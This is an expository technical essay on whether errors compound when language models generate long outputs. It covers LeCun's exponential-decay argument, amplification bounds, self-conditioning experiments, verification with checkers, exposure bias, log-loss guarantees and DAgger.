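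| Steps in the examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 59.5% |
| Full working | 81.5% |
| True but irrelevant facts about the cities | 2.5% |
| Irrelevant facts plus some useful steps (two versions) | 66% and 80% |

An ideal predictor could ignore the irrelevant facts, so the fall to 2.5% probably comes from how GPT-4 follows examples, not from a lack of information about the task.

Hu and colleagues also trained transformers from scratch to learn a new function from examples in the prompt. When the function was a small neural network, showing the outputs of its hidden layer reduced the error considerably, while showing its final weights helped only slightly. When the function was a decision tree, showing the values that determined the path through the tree made learning faster, but after 100 examples the error was about 0.12 with or without them.

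## Do errors grow or shrink when a model reads its own output?

In a rollout, one wrong step can mislead everything after it. The best-known argument that this makes long outputs hopeless comes from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then at Meta. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, defines e as the probability that any one token takes the text outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

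P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ.

If the error rate e is 0.01, a 100-token answer is correct 37% of the time and a 500-token answer only about 0.7% of the time. Halving the error rate raises the figure for 500 tokens to 8%. LeCun concludes that such models "are doomed" and that only a major redesign could fix them. He repeated the claim at a New York University seminar in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

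If e were the same for every kind of answer, a direct answer of five tokens would be right 95% of the time, and a 500-token chain of thought would almost never be right. In practice, chains of thought often raise accuracy, so the formula must leave something out. People usually read it as assuming that errors are independent, that the model can never repair one, and that every token is essential.

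### Do errors strike at random?

Sawtell-Rickson (2025) notes in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* that LeCun himself called the independence of errors a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. Suppose a model makes no errors on 90% of prompts and gets a tenth of the tokens wrong on the rest. Its average error rate is still 1%, but about 90% of its 500-token answers contain no errors.

The formula holds under a weaker condition than independence. By the chain rule of probability, the chance that a text has no errors is the product of the chances that each token is correct given that all earlier tokens were. If each of those chances is 0.99, the formula holds. The model's behavior after its first mistake doesn't affect the formula, but it does determine whether the final answer can still be right.

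### Does every token matter?

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that a few "key" tokens decide whether a text is right. With k key tokens among n, they propose

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ · (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where e_key and e_non are the error rates for key tokens and for the rest. They cite a measurement in which about 9% of the tokens in natural text depended on distant context. In a 500-token answer, that makes 45 key tokens. If the model gets 1% of these wrong and errors elsewhere do no harm, the answer is right 64% of the time.

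This reply fails if errors fall mostly on the key tokens. If every error falls on a key token and the average error rate over the whole text is still 1%, then the error rate on key tokens, e_key, is 11% and the answer is right only 0.5% of the time. The reply also requires key tokens to make up a smaller share of longer texts. If their share stays at 9%, accuracy still decays exponentially, only more slowly. Arbuzov and colleagues suppose that the number of key tokens, k, grows like log n or √n, where n is the text's length, or stops growing. They acknowledge that nobody has measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark.

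### What repair does to the formula

Suppose a model's working is either right or wrong after each step. At each step, right working becomes wrong with probability 0.01, and the model corrects wrong working with probability r. In the long run, the working becomes wrong as often as the model corrects it, so the share of steps after which it is right is r/(r + 0.01).

| Probability of repair per step | Long-run share of right states |
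|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.001 | 9% |
| 0.01 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 91% |

With a repair probability of 0.1, the share falls to 94% after ten steps and then levels off at 91%. The chance of making no mistakes in 500 steps is still 0.7%, but in a calculation only the last state has to be correct. Avoiding every mistake matters more for an agent that deletes files or sends emails along the way, because a correction may come too late.

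Under LeCun's definition of e, a text that has left the set of correct answers cannot return to it, so a mistake that the model later corrects does not count towards e. The formula holds if e is defined this way and is constant, but e is then the rate of errors that cannot be corrected, which may be far below the rate of wrong tokens.

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, turns the argument into a theorem. The theorem assumes that later tokens can never reduce the distance between the generated text and a reference text. It also assumes that, while the text is still acceptable, each new token has a probability of at least ε of being unacceptable by itself. The text then stays acceptable for L tokens with probability at most exp(−εL), whether or not the errors are independent. Because the first assumption rules out recovery, the theorem does not show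 that language models cannot recover from errors.

Models might rarely repair their own errors. The forum post *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* reproduces a comment about a model that writes chess commentary and mistakenly says that a player has captured the queen. Chess books rarely contain this kind of mistake, so the model has little training in how to continue after one. It continues as if the capture had happened, and its next moves make even less sense.

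Gwern, a writer on AI, replied that models sometimes write a wrong estimate in their reasoning and then revise it, so the probability of error can fall as a text gets longer. Another comment under *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* suggests that a model's ability to recover from a mistake depends on whether its training text shows similar mistakes followed by correct text. Web text contains many small grammatical slips of this kind, so a model learns to continue correctly after one. Scientific papers rarely show a wrong derivation and its correction, so errors in that kind of text should be harder to recover from. Separate theorems address whether next-token training can guarantee recovery.

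### Splitting the risk in two

Zhang and colleagues, who use the 7 × 26 example, ask how far wrong a chain goes rather than whether it contains an error. Let f be the model's answer to any question and g the true answer. Let Q_f be the last question in the chain when the model has supplied all the earlier answers, and Q_g the last question when those answers were all correct. For a loss ℓ that obeys the triangle inequality, such as absolute error, they show that

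E[ℓ(f(Q_f), g(x))] ≤ E[ℓ(f(Q_f), f(Q_g))] + E[ℓ(f(Q_g), g(Q_g))].

The left side is the expected loss of the rollout. The first term on the right is the trajectory-mismatch risk, which measures how much the model's last answer changes because its earlier answers led it to a different question. The last term is the oracle-trajectory risk, which is the model's error on the question it would have reached if its earlier answers had been correct. The inequality requires that a chain of correct answers ends in the right result, so that g(Q_g) equals g(x).

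If the model's only mistake is the earlier one, answering 15 for 7 × 2, its last question is 150 + 42 instead of 140 + 42. With absolute error as the loss, the trajectory mismatch is 10 and the oracle term is zero. The two terms can also add up to more than the actual loss, because errors can cancel. If the same model also made every sum 10 too low, it would give the correct answer, 182, but both terms would be 10.

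The oracle term captures the benefit of writing steps because it depends on how well the model answers 140 + 42 rather than 7 × 26. A rollout is certain to beat direct prediction if the two terms sum to less than the direct predictor's risk.

### Why a nearly perfect model can still fail

The mismatch can be large even when the oracle term is small. Zhang and colleagues call a function stable with constant c if a small change in its input changes its output by at most c times as much. If the function has several inputs, each has its own constant, and these must add up to no more than c. They then consider the stability of the model, the loss, and the rule that builds each new question.

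If any one of these is unstable, the mismatch can be as large as the loss allows, even if the other two are extremely stable, the oracle term is zero, and the model's answer to every possible question is arbitrarily close to the truth.

Suppose a model first estimates a patient's weight, then is asked for the adult dose if the estimate is at least 50 kg and for the child's dose otherwise. The patient weighs 50.01 kg, but the model estimates 49.99. It answers the second question exactly, so neither answer is off by more than 0.02, but an adult gets the child's dose. Here the rule for choosing the next question is unstable. The same kind of failure can occur if the model gives very different answers to nearly identical questions, or if the loss counts only exact matches and so penalizes 182.001 as much as 500 when the correct answer is 182.

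The theorem shows that such cases exist, but they may be rare. Even so, it rules out any general guarantee based only on a model's single-step accuracy.

### The amplification factor

With stability, the mismatch has a limit. Let φ be the stability constant of the model, δ that of the rule that builds the questions, and λ that of the loss. Let d be the largest distance between the model's answer and the true one on any question. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a chain of K steps,

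trajectory-mismatch risk ≤ (λ/2) · φδ · α · d,

where α is the amplification factor.

To see where α comes from, compare the model's chain with the correct one when each question depends on the previous answer. Both start with the same question, so the first answers differ by at most d and the second questions by at most δd. The model turns that difference into at most φδd and adds a new error of up to d. The third questions therefore differ by at most δ(1 + φδ)d. Continuing to the last question gives δαd, with

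α = 1 + φδ + (φδ)² + … + (φδ)ᴷ⁻².

With δ = 1, the factor takes these values:

| Steps | φ = 0.5 | φ = 1 | φ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.9 | 4 | 8.1 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 9 | 75 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 19 | 4,432 |

When φδ is below 1, each step shrinks the errors it inherits, so only recent errors matter, much as with repair. Errors add up when φδ is 1 and grow exponentially when it is above 1. For absolute error, λ is 2. If the model is never off by more than 0.01, the final mismatch after ten steps is therefore at most 0.01 for φ = 0.5, 0.09 for φ = 1 and 1.12 for φ = 1.5.

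Errors can grow even when the product φδ is below 1, if the model shrinks differences but the rule for building questions enlarges them. With φ = 0.5 and δ = 1.5, the product is 0.75 and the sum above would give a factor of 3.7 for ten steps, but the true factor is about 30. This is because a question can depend directly on an earlier question instead of on the model's answer to it, and the difference then grows by a factor of 1.5 each time without the model halving it. In the worst case, the chain picks up errors from the model's answers in two steps and then enlarges them in the next seven, which gives 1.75 × 1.5⁷. Zhang and colleagues have a separate formula for α for such combinations.

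For every combination of constants, there is an example that reaches the bound exactly, so nobody can improve it without further assumptions. Typical chains may do much better. The bound also uses the model's worst error on any question, not its average error. When text is compared by exact match, d is 1 if the model gets even one question wrong, so the bound is not useful for a model that is right 99% of the time.

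The theory leaves out sampling and fixes the number of steps in advance. Zhang and colleagues expect that including sampling would complicate the notation without fundamentally changing the theory, but they have not proved this.

### Measuring amplification in a trained network

The constants φ and δ are hard to find for a real model. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Stability of Multi-Step Reasoning via Error Amplification*, instead calculate amplification from the network's derivatives. For each pair of steps, they find the largest factor by which a small change in the earlier output can grow in the later one. They multiply these factors along every path between the two steps and add the products.

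Suppose that in a chain of three steps, the factor is 0.5 from step 1 to step 2, 0.5 from step 2 to step 3, and 0.2 directly from step 1 to step 3. An error at step 1 then reaches step 3 with a total factor of 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.45. The sum of such factors over all earlier steps, weighted by the model's error at each step under teacher forcing, limits how much worse the last step is in a rollout than with teacher forcing. (A further term covers the curvature that derivatives miss.)

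If each step depends only on the one before, the result is the same kind of geometric series as in Zhang and colleagues' theory. But a language model can attend to every earlier step, and many weak influences can add up. If every earlier step has a factor of only 0.2, the total is about 4 for a chain of ten steps and about 7,600 for a chain of fifty.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned three small language models to run graph algorithms, such as finding shortest paths, on graphs with ten nodes. As chains lengthened from one to six steps, both the bound and the actual gap between rollout and teacher forcing grew steeply. The bound was about eight times the gap for Qwen-1.5B, but 100,000 to a million times the gap for Llama-1B and Gemma-2B. It is therefore not much use for predicting the size of an error, though it ranked three training methods correctly on those last two models.

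The measure also treats the model's output as a smooth average over possible tokens. In real decoding, the model picks one token, and a tiny change in the probabilities can change which one it picks. The calculation therefore leaves out a possible source of instability.

Errors do not always grow. When Li and colleagues trained small transformers to improve an estimate of hidden weights step by step, each step multiplied the previous step's error by a factor below 1, so errors shrank. For language models, they left some steps out of the training chains, which cut the measured amplification by a factor of 92 on one algorithm and 181 on another. The remaining steps were harder, so the error at each step rose, and a chain of intermediate length worked best.

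Their results also show that generating intermediate steps can lower accuracy. On depth-first search, Qwen-1.5B reached 71.4% accuracy when it answered directly, but 54.6% when it trained on full chains. With shortened chains and coarsely rounded weights during training, it reached 74.4%. On Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm, however, full chains raised accuracy from 53.3% to 73.1%.

### Running sums with planted mistakes

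Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested directly whether a model's past mistakes cause new ones. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In every turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running sum. The model needed no plan or outside knowledge, and it had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

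All the models except the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A constant error rate would have to be about 4.5% per turn to produce that result, which does not fit the nearly perfect start, so the models were getting worse as they went on.

A longer text might cause this by itself, so Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors. They then measured accuracy at turn 100, counting a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the previous sum, even if that sum was already wrong.

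Even when the history was completely correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which shows that length alone reduces accuracy. Accuracy fell further when the history contained more errors. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. They suggest that it occurs because models are trained to continue a text in the way it has gone so far, and a text full of wrong sums is most likely to continue with another wrong sum.

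Larger models overcame the effect of length but not the effect of earlier errors. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they still got worse as the share of errors in the history rose. In the repair example, this means that the probability of a new mistake rises with the number of earlier ones instead of staying fixed at e.

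Qwen3 models in thinking mode, which write out reasoning before each answer, did not have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not fix it, so the difference may come from reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results instead of likely continuations. Thinking mode also drops the reasoning from earlier turns, and in the reasoning Sinha and colleagues inspected, the models did not refer to their previous answers.

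Other remedies had mixed results:

- Showing the model only its most recent turns helped considerably. This works for a running sum because the last total contains everything the model needs.
- Asking the model to check its previous total helped Gemma 3 at first, but the checks used up its context and accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes in the check itself.
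- A majority vote over many short answers, with as many tokens in total as a chain of thought, helped only slightly.

How fast errors build up also depends on how hard each step is. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), Qwen3 models of the same sizes kept a written counter without errors. The counter increased only in steps of one, whereas each turn of the running sum takes a lookup and a two-digit addition.

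In a further test, Sinha and colleagues gave the models all the words at once and looked for the longest list they could sum correctly at least 80% of the time. With thinking, GPT-5 reached 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the error rate was constant and no errors were corrected, GPT-5 could have made at most one error in about 10,000 additions. At a 1% error rate, the usual illustration of LeCun's formula, its chance of summing a list that long correctly would be about three in ten billion. These models, which date from 2025, left uncorrected errors far less often than that 1%.

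The same effect probably occurs in more realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues read notes on failed runs by AI agents and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. They caution that judging which steps are wrong in such tasks is often subjective.

### Finding the mistake

An error can't be corrected until something detects it. *ReflectPO* (2026) had a stronger model look for mistakes in the work of agents based on Qwen3-8B. The stronger model found at least one mistake in 79% of runs on one benchmark and 96% on another, and the agents did not reliably notice and correct them. Errors are also harder to find in longer runs. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), models judged the steps of other agents. On the longest quarter of runs, their accuracy was 4 to 13 points lower than usual at judging single steps and 11 to 22 points lower at finding the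 first error.

A model that reviews its own work can also spoil correct answers. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and its review corrects 30% of its wrong answers but spoils 10% of its right ones. Its accuracy falls to 78%. For a model that starts at 95%, the same review lowers accuracy to 87%, because there are more right answers to spoil. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents, concludes that self-correction without outside feedback does not reliably improve reasoning and can make it worse. It also describes a hypothesis that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which they are especially bad at finding themselves.

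Even an unreliable model can do well if it generates several chains and an outside checker, such as a test suite for code, picks out a correct one. If each chain succeeds with probability A, independently of the others, then at least one of K chains succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − A)ᴷ. For A = 0.2 and K = 10, a perfect checker would find a correct answer 89% of the time.

An imperfect checker limits how much sampling more chains can help. Suppose each chain is right 20% of the time, and the checker accepts every right answer and a tenth of the wrong ones. Then only 0.2/(0.2 + 0.08), or 71%, of accepted answers are right. Taking the first accepted answer succeeds 69% of the time with ten chains, and adding more chains cannot raise that above 71%.

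The formula also applies to a single problem, not to an average over many. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on pairs of mathematics problems and counted a run as a success only if both answers were right. Single runs succeeded 8.2% of the time on average. With 32 runs for one model and 128 for the others, at least one run succeeded for 33.3% of the pairs. Putting 8.2% into the formula would give over 90%. Success rates evidently differ a great deal between pairs, and extra runs do little for problems that a model almost never solves.

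Without a checker, one can take the most common answer from several chains. Arbuzov and colleagues point out that this works when different chains make different mistakes. If 20% of chains reach the right answer and the rest are spread over many wrong ones, the right answer is the most common. But if 30% make the same mistake, their wrong answer is chosen instead, and sampling more chains makes this more certain.

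### Checking along the way

Checking a chain only at the end wastes correct work. With an error rate of 1% per token and no repair, a 500-token chain succeeds 0.7% of the time, so the model needs about 152 attempts on average, or 76,000 tokens, to get a correct one. If a perfect checker instead inspects every 50 tokens and the model redoes only the segments that fail, each segment succeeds 60% of the time and the whole chain takes about 830 tokens on average.

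A checker can work in this way only if it can judge unfinished text. Majumdar argues that this is often possible for code, because a type error shows up close to where it occurs, but not for a poem, because a word's fit may depend on lines that haven't been written yet. *LEAD* (2026) addresses a related problem in long puzzles. Giving the model each step in isolation keeps old errors from affecting its output, but also removes the context it needs to detect errors. *LEAD* therefore keeps some local context and looks a few steps ahead to check each step before accepting it.

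The checker's own errors build up along the chain. If it lets through a tenth of the wrong 50-token segments, about 6% of the accepted segments are wrong, and all ten are right only 53% of the time. Liu and colleagues give a general bound. Suppose a task has N steps and the model may try each one up to R times. If the checker rejects an attempt with probability at most ρ, and a share of at most α of the accepted results are wrong (this α is unrelated to the amplification factor), then every step is right with probability at least

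[(1 − ρᴿ)(1 − α)]ᴺ.

Allowing more tries per step makes the model less likely to run out of them, but it does not change α, because the process keeps the first result that passes. In Liu and colleagues' example, a task has 100 steps, the checker rejects half of all attempts, and the model has up to 12 tries per step. If 0.02% of accepted results are wrong, the bound is over 95.6%, and the task takes fewer than 200 attempts on average. If 1% are wrong, the bound drops to 36%.

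The factor (1 − α)ᴺ has the same form as LeCun's formula, except that α measures the errors the checker misses instead of the model's own errors. Guaranteeing 95% reliability over 100 steps requires that no more than about one in 2,000 accepted results be wrong, unless later steps can correct the errors.

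## Does next-token training stop errors from growing with length?

In teacher forcing, a model trains only on correct prefixes, but in a rollout it has to continue its own text, mistakes included. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. They first studied it in imitation learning, where a program learns a task from an expert's demonstrations. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes a program that learned to steer a car in a video game by predicting a person's steering from the image on the screen. It predicted well even on held-out images, yet it failed three or four times per lap, and more data did not fix this. Small steering errors took the car towards the edge of the road, where the person had rarely driven, so the program had few examples of how to get back.

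Next-token prediction is the same problem, except that the situation is the text so far instead of the road, and the action is the next token.

### How one mistake becomes many

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved the classic bound on the damage. Suppose a task has T steps, each costing between 0 and 1. Let ε be the probability that the learner acts differently from the expert, averaged over the situations the expert gets into. If J is the expected total cost, then

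J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε.

Attia and Dayan (2018), in *Global overview of Imitation Learning*, write out the proof, which has three steps.

1. Until its first mistake, the learner is in situations that the expert would also have reached, so the error rates measured there still apply.
2. If εᵢ is the error rate at step i, the learner has made a mistake by step t with probability at most ε₁ + … + εₜ.
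3. After a mistake, assume the worst, which is a cost of 1 at every step. Over T steps, the extra cost is at most T(ε₁ + … + ε_T), which equals T²ε.

The bound is tight. Suppose a task has 100 steps and the learner errs only on the first, with probability 0.1, so that ε is 0.001. If a wrong first step makes all 100 steps wrong, the expected number of mistakes is 10, which equals T²ε.

Errors can also grow this way when they are spread evenly. Suppose the task is to repeat one bit T times, and the model copies the previous bit but flips it with probability ε. After a flip, it goes on copying the wrong bit until it happens to flip again. The expected number of wrong bits is

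T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1))/(4ε) + 1/2,

a formula that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, quote from earlier work on sequence prediction. For ε = 0.001 it gives these values:

| Length T | Expected mistakes with teacher forcing | Expected mistakes in a rollout | T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.1 |
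| 100 | 0.1 | 4.7 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 284 | 1,000 |

After a flip, a model that always copied the first bit would recover at the next step. But in correct text the first bit and the previous bit are always the same, so the model cannot learn from the training data which one to copy.

The bound takes ε as given, but how small training makes ε depends on the length of the training sequences.

### What log loss guarantees for whole sequences

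Foster, Block and Misra changed the picture in 2024 by analysing log loss on whole sequences. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, restate their result for language models. It measures the gap between two distributions P and Q over complete sequences by the squared Hellinger distance,

D²(P, Q) = Σ_y (√P(y) − √Q(y))²,

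which in this version runs from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for distributions that never overlap. Suppose that the learner chooses from a finite class F of models, that F contains the true distribution, and that training finds the model with the lowest total log loss on n independent sequences. Then with probability at least 1 − δ,

D²(P_learned, P_true) ≤ 2 log(|F|/δ) / n.

The length T does not appear. A short argument gives the bound:

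1. Because log losses add up over positions, next-token training picks the model that gives the training sequences the highest probability.
2. Take a wrong model at squared distance h² from the truth. For a random true sequence, the square root of the ratio between the model's probability and the true probability averages 1 − h²/2. Over n independent sequences, the average of the product is at most e^(−nh²/2).
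3. By Markov's inequality, the wrong model then fits the data at least as well as the true one with probability at most e^(−nh²/2). Multiplying by |F| covers all the wrong models, and setting the result equal to δ gives the bound.

The distance D also limits how much worse generated sequences can be than true ones. If we score each complete sequence from 0 to 1, the learned model's expected score is at most D lower. With a million models, 10,000 training sequences and δ = 0.01, D is at most 0.061, regardless of sequence length.

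This does not contradict the quadratic bound. In the copying task, a model that flips one bit in a thousand gives 10,000 correct sequences of 100 bits a joint probability of about e^(−1000), while exact copying gives them probability 1, so training would rule out the flipping model. After training on n sequences of T bits, only models with a flip rate of around 1/(nT) or lower remain plausible, and their rollouts of T bits contain an error with probability at most about 1/n. This probability does not grow with T because longer training sequences provide more evidence against models that make errors, which offsets the extra chances for error in a longer rollout.

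The guarantee is stated in terms of the number of training sequences, so the number of training tokens still grows with T, and it doesn't cover rollouts longer than the training sequences. It also requires that log |F| not grow with T, which is reasonable when one network produces every token but not when each position has its own parameters. The score for a whole sequence cannot exceed 1, so the bound on the expected *number* of mistakes is T times larger.

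Rohatgi and colleagues note that, even in the well-specified case, log loss depends less on length than squared loss or a count of wrong tokens do.

### When no model in the class is right

Suppose 99% of documents consist of the word "yes" repeated T times, and the other 1% of "no" repeated T times. Suppose also that every available model ignores earlier words and writes "no" with some fixed probability q. None of these models matches the true process, which produces both kinds of document but never mixes the two words. Log loss is lowest at q = 0.01, the overall frequency of "no". For documents longer than one word, a model that writes almost only "yes" is better, because it misses 1% of documents but reproduces the rest.

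| Length T | Unmixed documents from the log-loss model | Squared distance, log-loss model | Squared distance, best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 37% | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 1.99 | 0.01 |

At ten words, the log-loss model's squared distance from the truth is about ten times that of the best model, and at 100 words it is about 80 times. More data would not help, since q = 0.01 minimizes log loss even with unlimited data. The "yes" model has a higher log loss overall because its enormous loss on a document full of "no" outweighs its better fit to the other 99%.

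Rohatgi and colleagues ask how large this ratio can get in general. They call C an approximation ratio if, apart from an error that vanishes with more data, the learned model's squared distance from the truth is at most C times that of the best model in the class. Leaving out constants, they find:

| Method | Approximation ratio | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token log loss | About T · log W | Ordinary training |
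| Any loss that treats tokens one at a time | At least proportional to T | Any amount |
| ρ-estimator | Constant | Impractical for large classes |
| Learning in blocks of K tokens, for a two-token vocabulary | About T/K | Polynomial for fixed K, but grows fast with K |

Here W is the largest factor by which any model in the class underestimates the probability of a token. If a model can give probability zero to a token that occurs, W is infinite and the ratio can be infinite too. When a small model learns from a large one, the large model's probabilities are often available. Mixing a little of them into the small model's predictions during training replaces log W with a term that grows only logarithmically in T and n.

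Suppose the best model in the class is at distance 0.01 from the truth, so its expected score is at most 0.01 too low. With 1,000 tokens and a ratio of 1,000, the squared distance can rise from 0.0001 to 0.1, and the score can fall by up to 0.32. The loss in score therefore grows like √T, much more slowly than T².

The ρ-estimator, a method from statistics, compares models on whole sequences and limits how much any one sequence can count. For each sequence it takes the ratio x of two models' probabilities and computes

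τ(x) = (√(1/x) − 1) / (√(1/x) + 1),

which always lies between −1 and 1. A document of "no" can then count against the "yes" model by at most 1, and on 100-word documents the comparison favours the "yes" model over the one with q = 0.01. But x multiplies the ratios at all T positions, so the score doesn't split into a sum of token losses. The method must also find the model that does best against its strongest rival, which is much harder than minimising a single loss.

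Rohatgi and colleagues prove that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient method can do nearly as well in general. They study a simple language model in which the next token's probability depends on a weighted sum of fixed features. For this model, they show that no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve certain ratios that grow more slowly than every positive power of T, assuming it is hard to find a hidden parity when some of the labels are wrong. The result does not rule out a ratio such as √T, and it does not apply when the learner can see the true probabilities.

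Learning in blocks partly solves this problem. It treats K tokens as a single unit and applies a version of the ρ-estimator to each block. With K = T^(1/3), the ratio falls to about T^(2/3), which for 1,000 tokens is 100 instead of 1,000. However, the running time grows almost exponentially in T^(2/3).

These are worst-case results, and the lower bound for token-by-token losses is a weak guide to practice. In its construction, the best model's squared distance from the truth is only 2^(−T), so multiplying it by T adds little error. The lower bound for log loss does not have this weakness, as the "yes" and "no" documents illustrate.

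### When the outputs are numbers

The log-loss guarantee relies on tokens being discrete. If one model always outputs 6.40 and another always outputs 6.41, their distributions don't overlap, so their Hellinger distance is at its maximum. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that a learner given n exact observations of a smooth enough function can predict its values to within about 1/n, but in the worst case almost never gets one exactly right. Guarantees that require exact matches then give no useful bound.

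They prove that errors can in fact grow exponentially. In their problems, a learner can reach an expected error of order εₙ on the expert's own states, where εₙ shrinks as the number n of demonstrations grows. But for any learning method that returns a simple controller, some problem in the family gives an expected extra cost of at least

C · min{1.05ᵀ · εₙ, c},

where C and the ceiling c do not depend on T or n. A simple controller responds smoothly to the current state, has no memory, and adds either no randomness or the same randomness everywhere. The factor 1.05ᵀ is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200.

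The expert in these problems is smooth and deterministic, and disturbances die out exponentially both under the expert's control and with no control at all. The theorem relies on the learner not knowing how the system responds to control. Suppose a deviation halves at every step without control. System A adds the controller's output to the deviation, and system B subtracts it. An expert for A could output −0.8 times the deviation, which multiplies the deviation by −0.3 at each step. The same controller in B multiplies it by 1.3, so after 20 steps the deviation is about 190 times as large. Likewise, an expert for B that outputs 0.8 times the deviation shrinks deviations in B but makes them grow in A.

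Simchowitz and colleagues use a more elaborate pair of systems, so that the demonstrations do not reveal which one the learner faces. Not steering would be safe in both, but it would not match the expert's demonstrations. Any simple controller that imitates the expert well makes one of the two systems unstable. Stability under the expert's controller is therefore not enough for the kind of bound that limits error amplification, which requires the system to be stable under the *learned* controller.

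The result does not always hold for more complicated controllers. In a simulation of one such hard system, errors compounded badly under ordinary regression on the expert's actions. A diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise, did better, and it improved further when it planned four or eight actions at a time and carried them out without checking the state in between. But random actions eventually did better than every learned controller, because the errors from random actions did not accumulate.

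Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of states also let plain regression avoid exponential growth in error. But if the system itself may be unstable, no method that learns only from expert demonstrations can avoid this growth in the worst case.

The theorem concerns controllers acting on a system whose responses are unknown, so it does not apply to a language model's tokens. Rounding the numbers to a finite set of values would not remove the problem, because the rounding errors can compound.

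### A shortcut that correct prefixes allow

Teacher forcing can also fail before any error has accumulated, as Bachmann and Nagarajan show with a path-finding task. The graph has one start node with several arms leading from it, none of which branch. The prompt lists the edges in random order and names the start and a goal at the end of one arm. The model has to write the path from the start to the goal.

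Suppose the edges are 2→6, 7→3, 9→4, 7→8, 3→9 and 8→2, the start is 7 and the goal is 4. The correct path is 7, 3, 9, 4. The only decision is whether to go from 7 to 3 or to 8, and it is made by tracing the path back from the goal, from 4 to 9 to 3.

With teacher forcing, the model instead learns a shortcut that doesn't require the goal. When it has to predict 9, the correct node 3 is already in its input, so it can look up the edge that starts at 3. It can predict 4 from 9 in the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's reactions.

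The cheat removes most of the useful training signal. Predicting 9 and 4 without seeing 3 would require the model to work out how the path connects to the goal, which would also help it choose 3. Once it can look up the later nodes, only the first choice still requires the search. For that choice, the model gets only the prompt and the right answer, which is end-to-end supervision of a problem with several hidden steps. So chain supervision doesn't help here, even though the training data contains the whole path.

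In Bachmann and Nagarajan's experiments, both transformers and Mamba, a different kind of sequence model, learned to choose an arm at random. With five arms, such a model writes the correct path 20% of the time. On a path with 20 nodes after the start, its per-node accuracy with teacher forcing is still 96%, because it always gets 19 of them right. With 100 nodes, this rises to 99.2%, while the rollout is still correct 20% of the time. Under LeCun's formula, the rollout's accuracy would fall as the path got longer, but here it stays the same because the model can only make a mistake at the first step.

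The log-loss guarantee is consistent with this. A model that guesses among five arms has an avoidable log loss of ln 5, about 1.6, on every path, so a better model exists and would have a lower log loss. But the guarantee assumes that training finds the best-fitting model and has enough examples for such a large class of models. Gradient descent on a big network may meet neither condition.

The difficulty disappears if the model writes the path backwards from the goal, because every node has one predecessor and each step is a simple lookup. Bachmann and Nagarajan also tried replacing the correct path in the input with meaningless tokens, so that the model had to predict all the nodes without the cheat. The model then learned the task for some graphs but not for others, because it had to learn a harder problem from the start.

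### Training on the model's own rollouts

The direct remedy for exposure bias is to train the model on the situations it gets itself into. Ross and colleagues do this with dataset aggregation, or DAgger. They run the current model, ask the expert what the right action would have been in every situation it reached, add these answers to all the earlier data and train again. After enough rounds, one of the models satisfies

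J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + u · T · ε + a constant.

Here ε is the error rate of the best single model on all the situations collected, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

If the expert can quickly correct a mistake, u is small and the cost grows in proportion to T instead of T². In the copying task, an expert who restores the original bit after a flip teaches the model to look at the first bit. With an error rate of 0.001, a 100-bit rollout then has 0.1 expected mistakes instead of 4.7. If the expert instead copies the latest bit, right or wrong, u can be as large as T and the bound is quadratic again.

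In the driving game, DAgger soon cut failures to almost none per lap, with the same number of labelled examples as ordinary training. Bagnell points out that the guarantee also allows another outcome, in which the collected situations are too varied for any model in the class to handle and ε is large. Rohatgi and colleagues' lower bound for token-by-token learning under misspecification also covers an older interactive method, which trains a separate model for each step on the situations that the earlier models produce. They leave open whether other interactive methods can do better.

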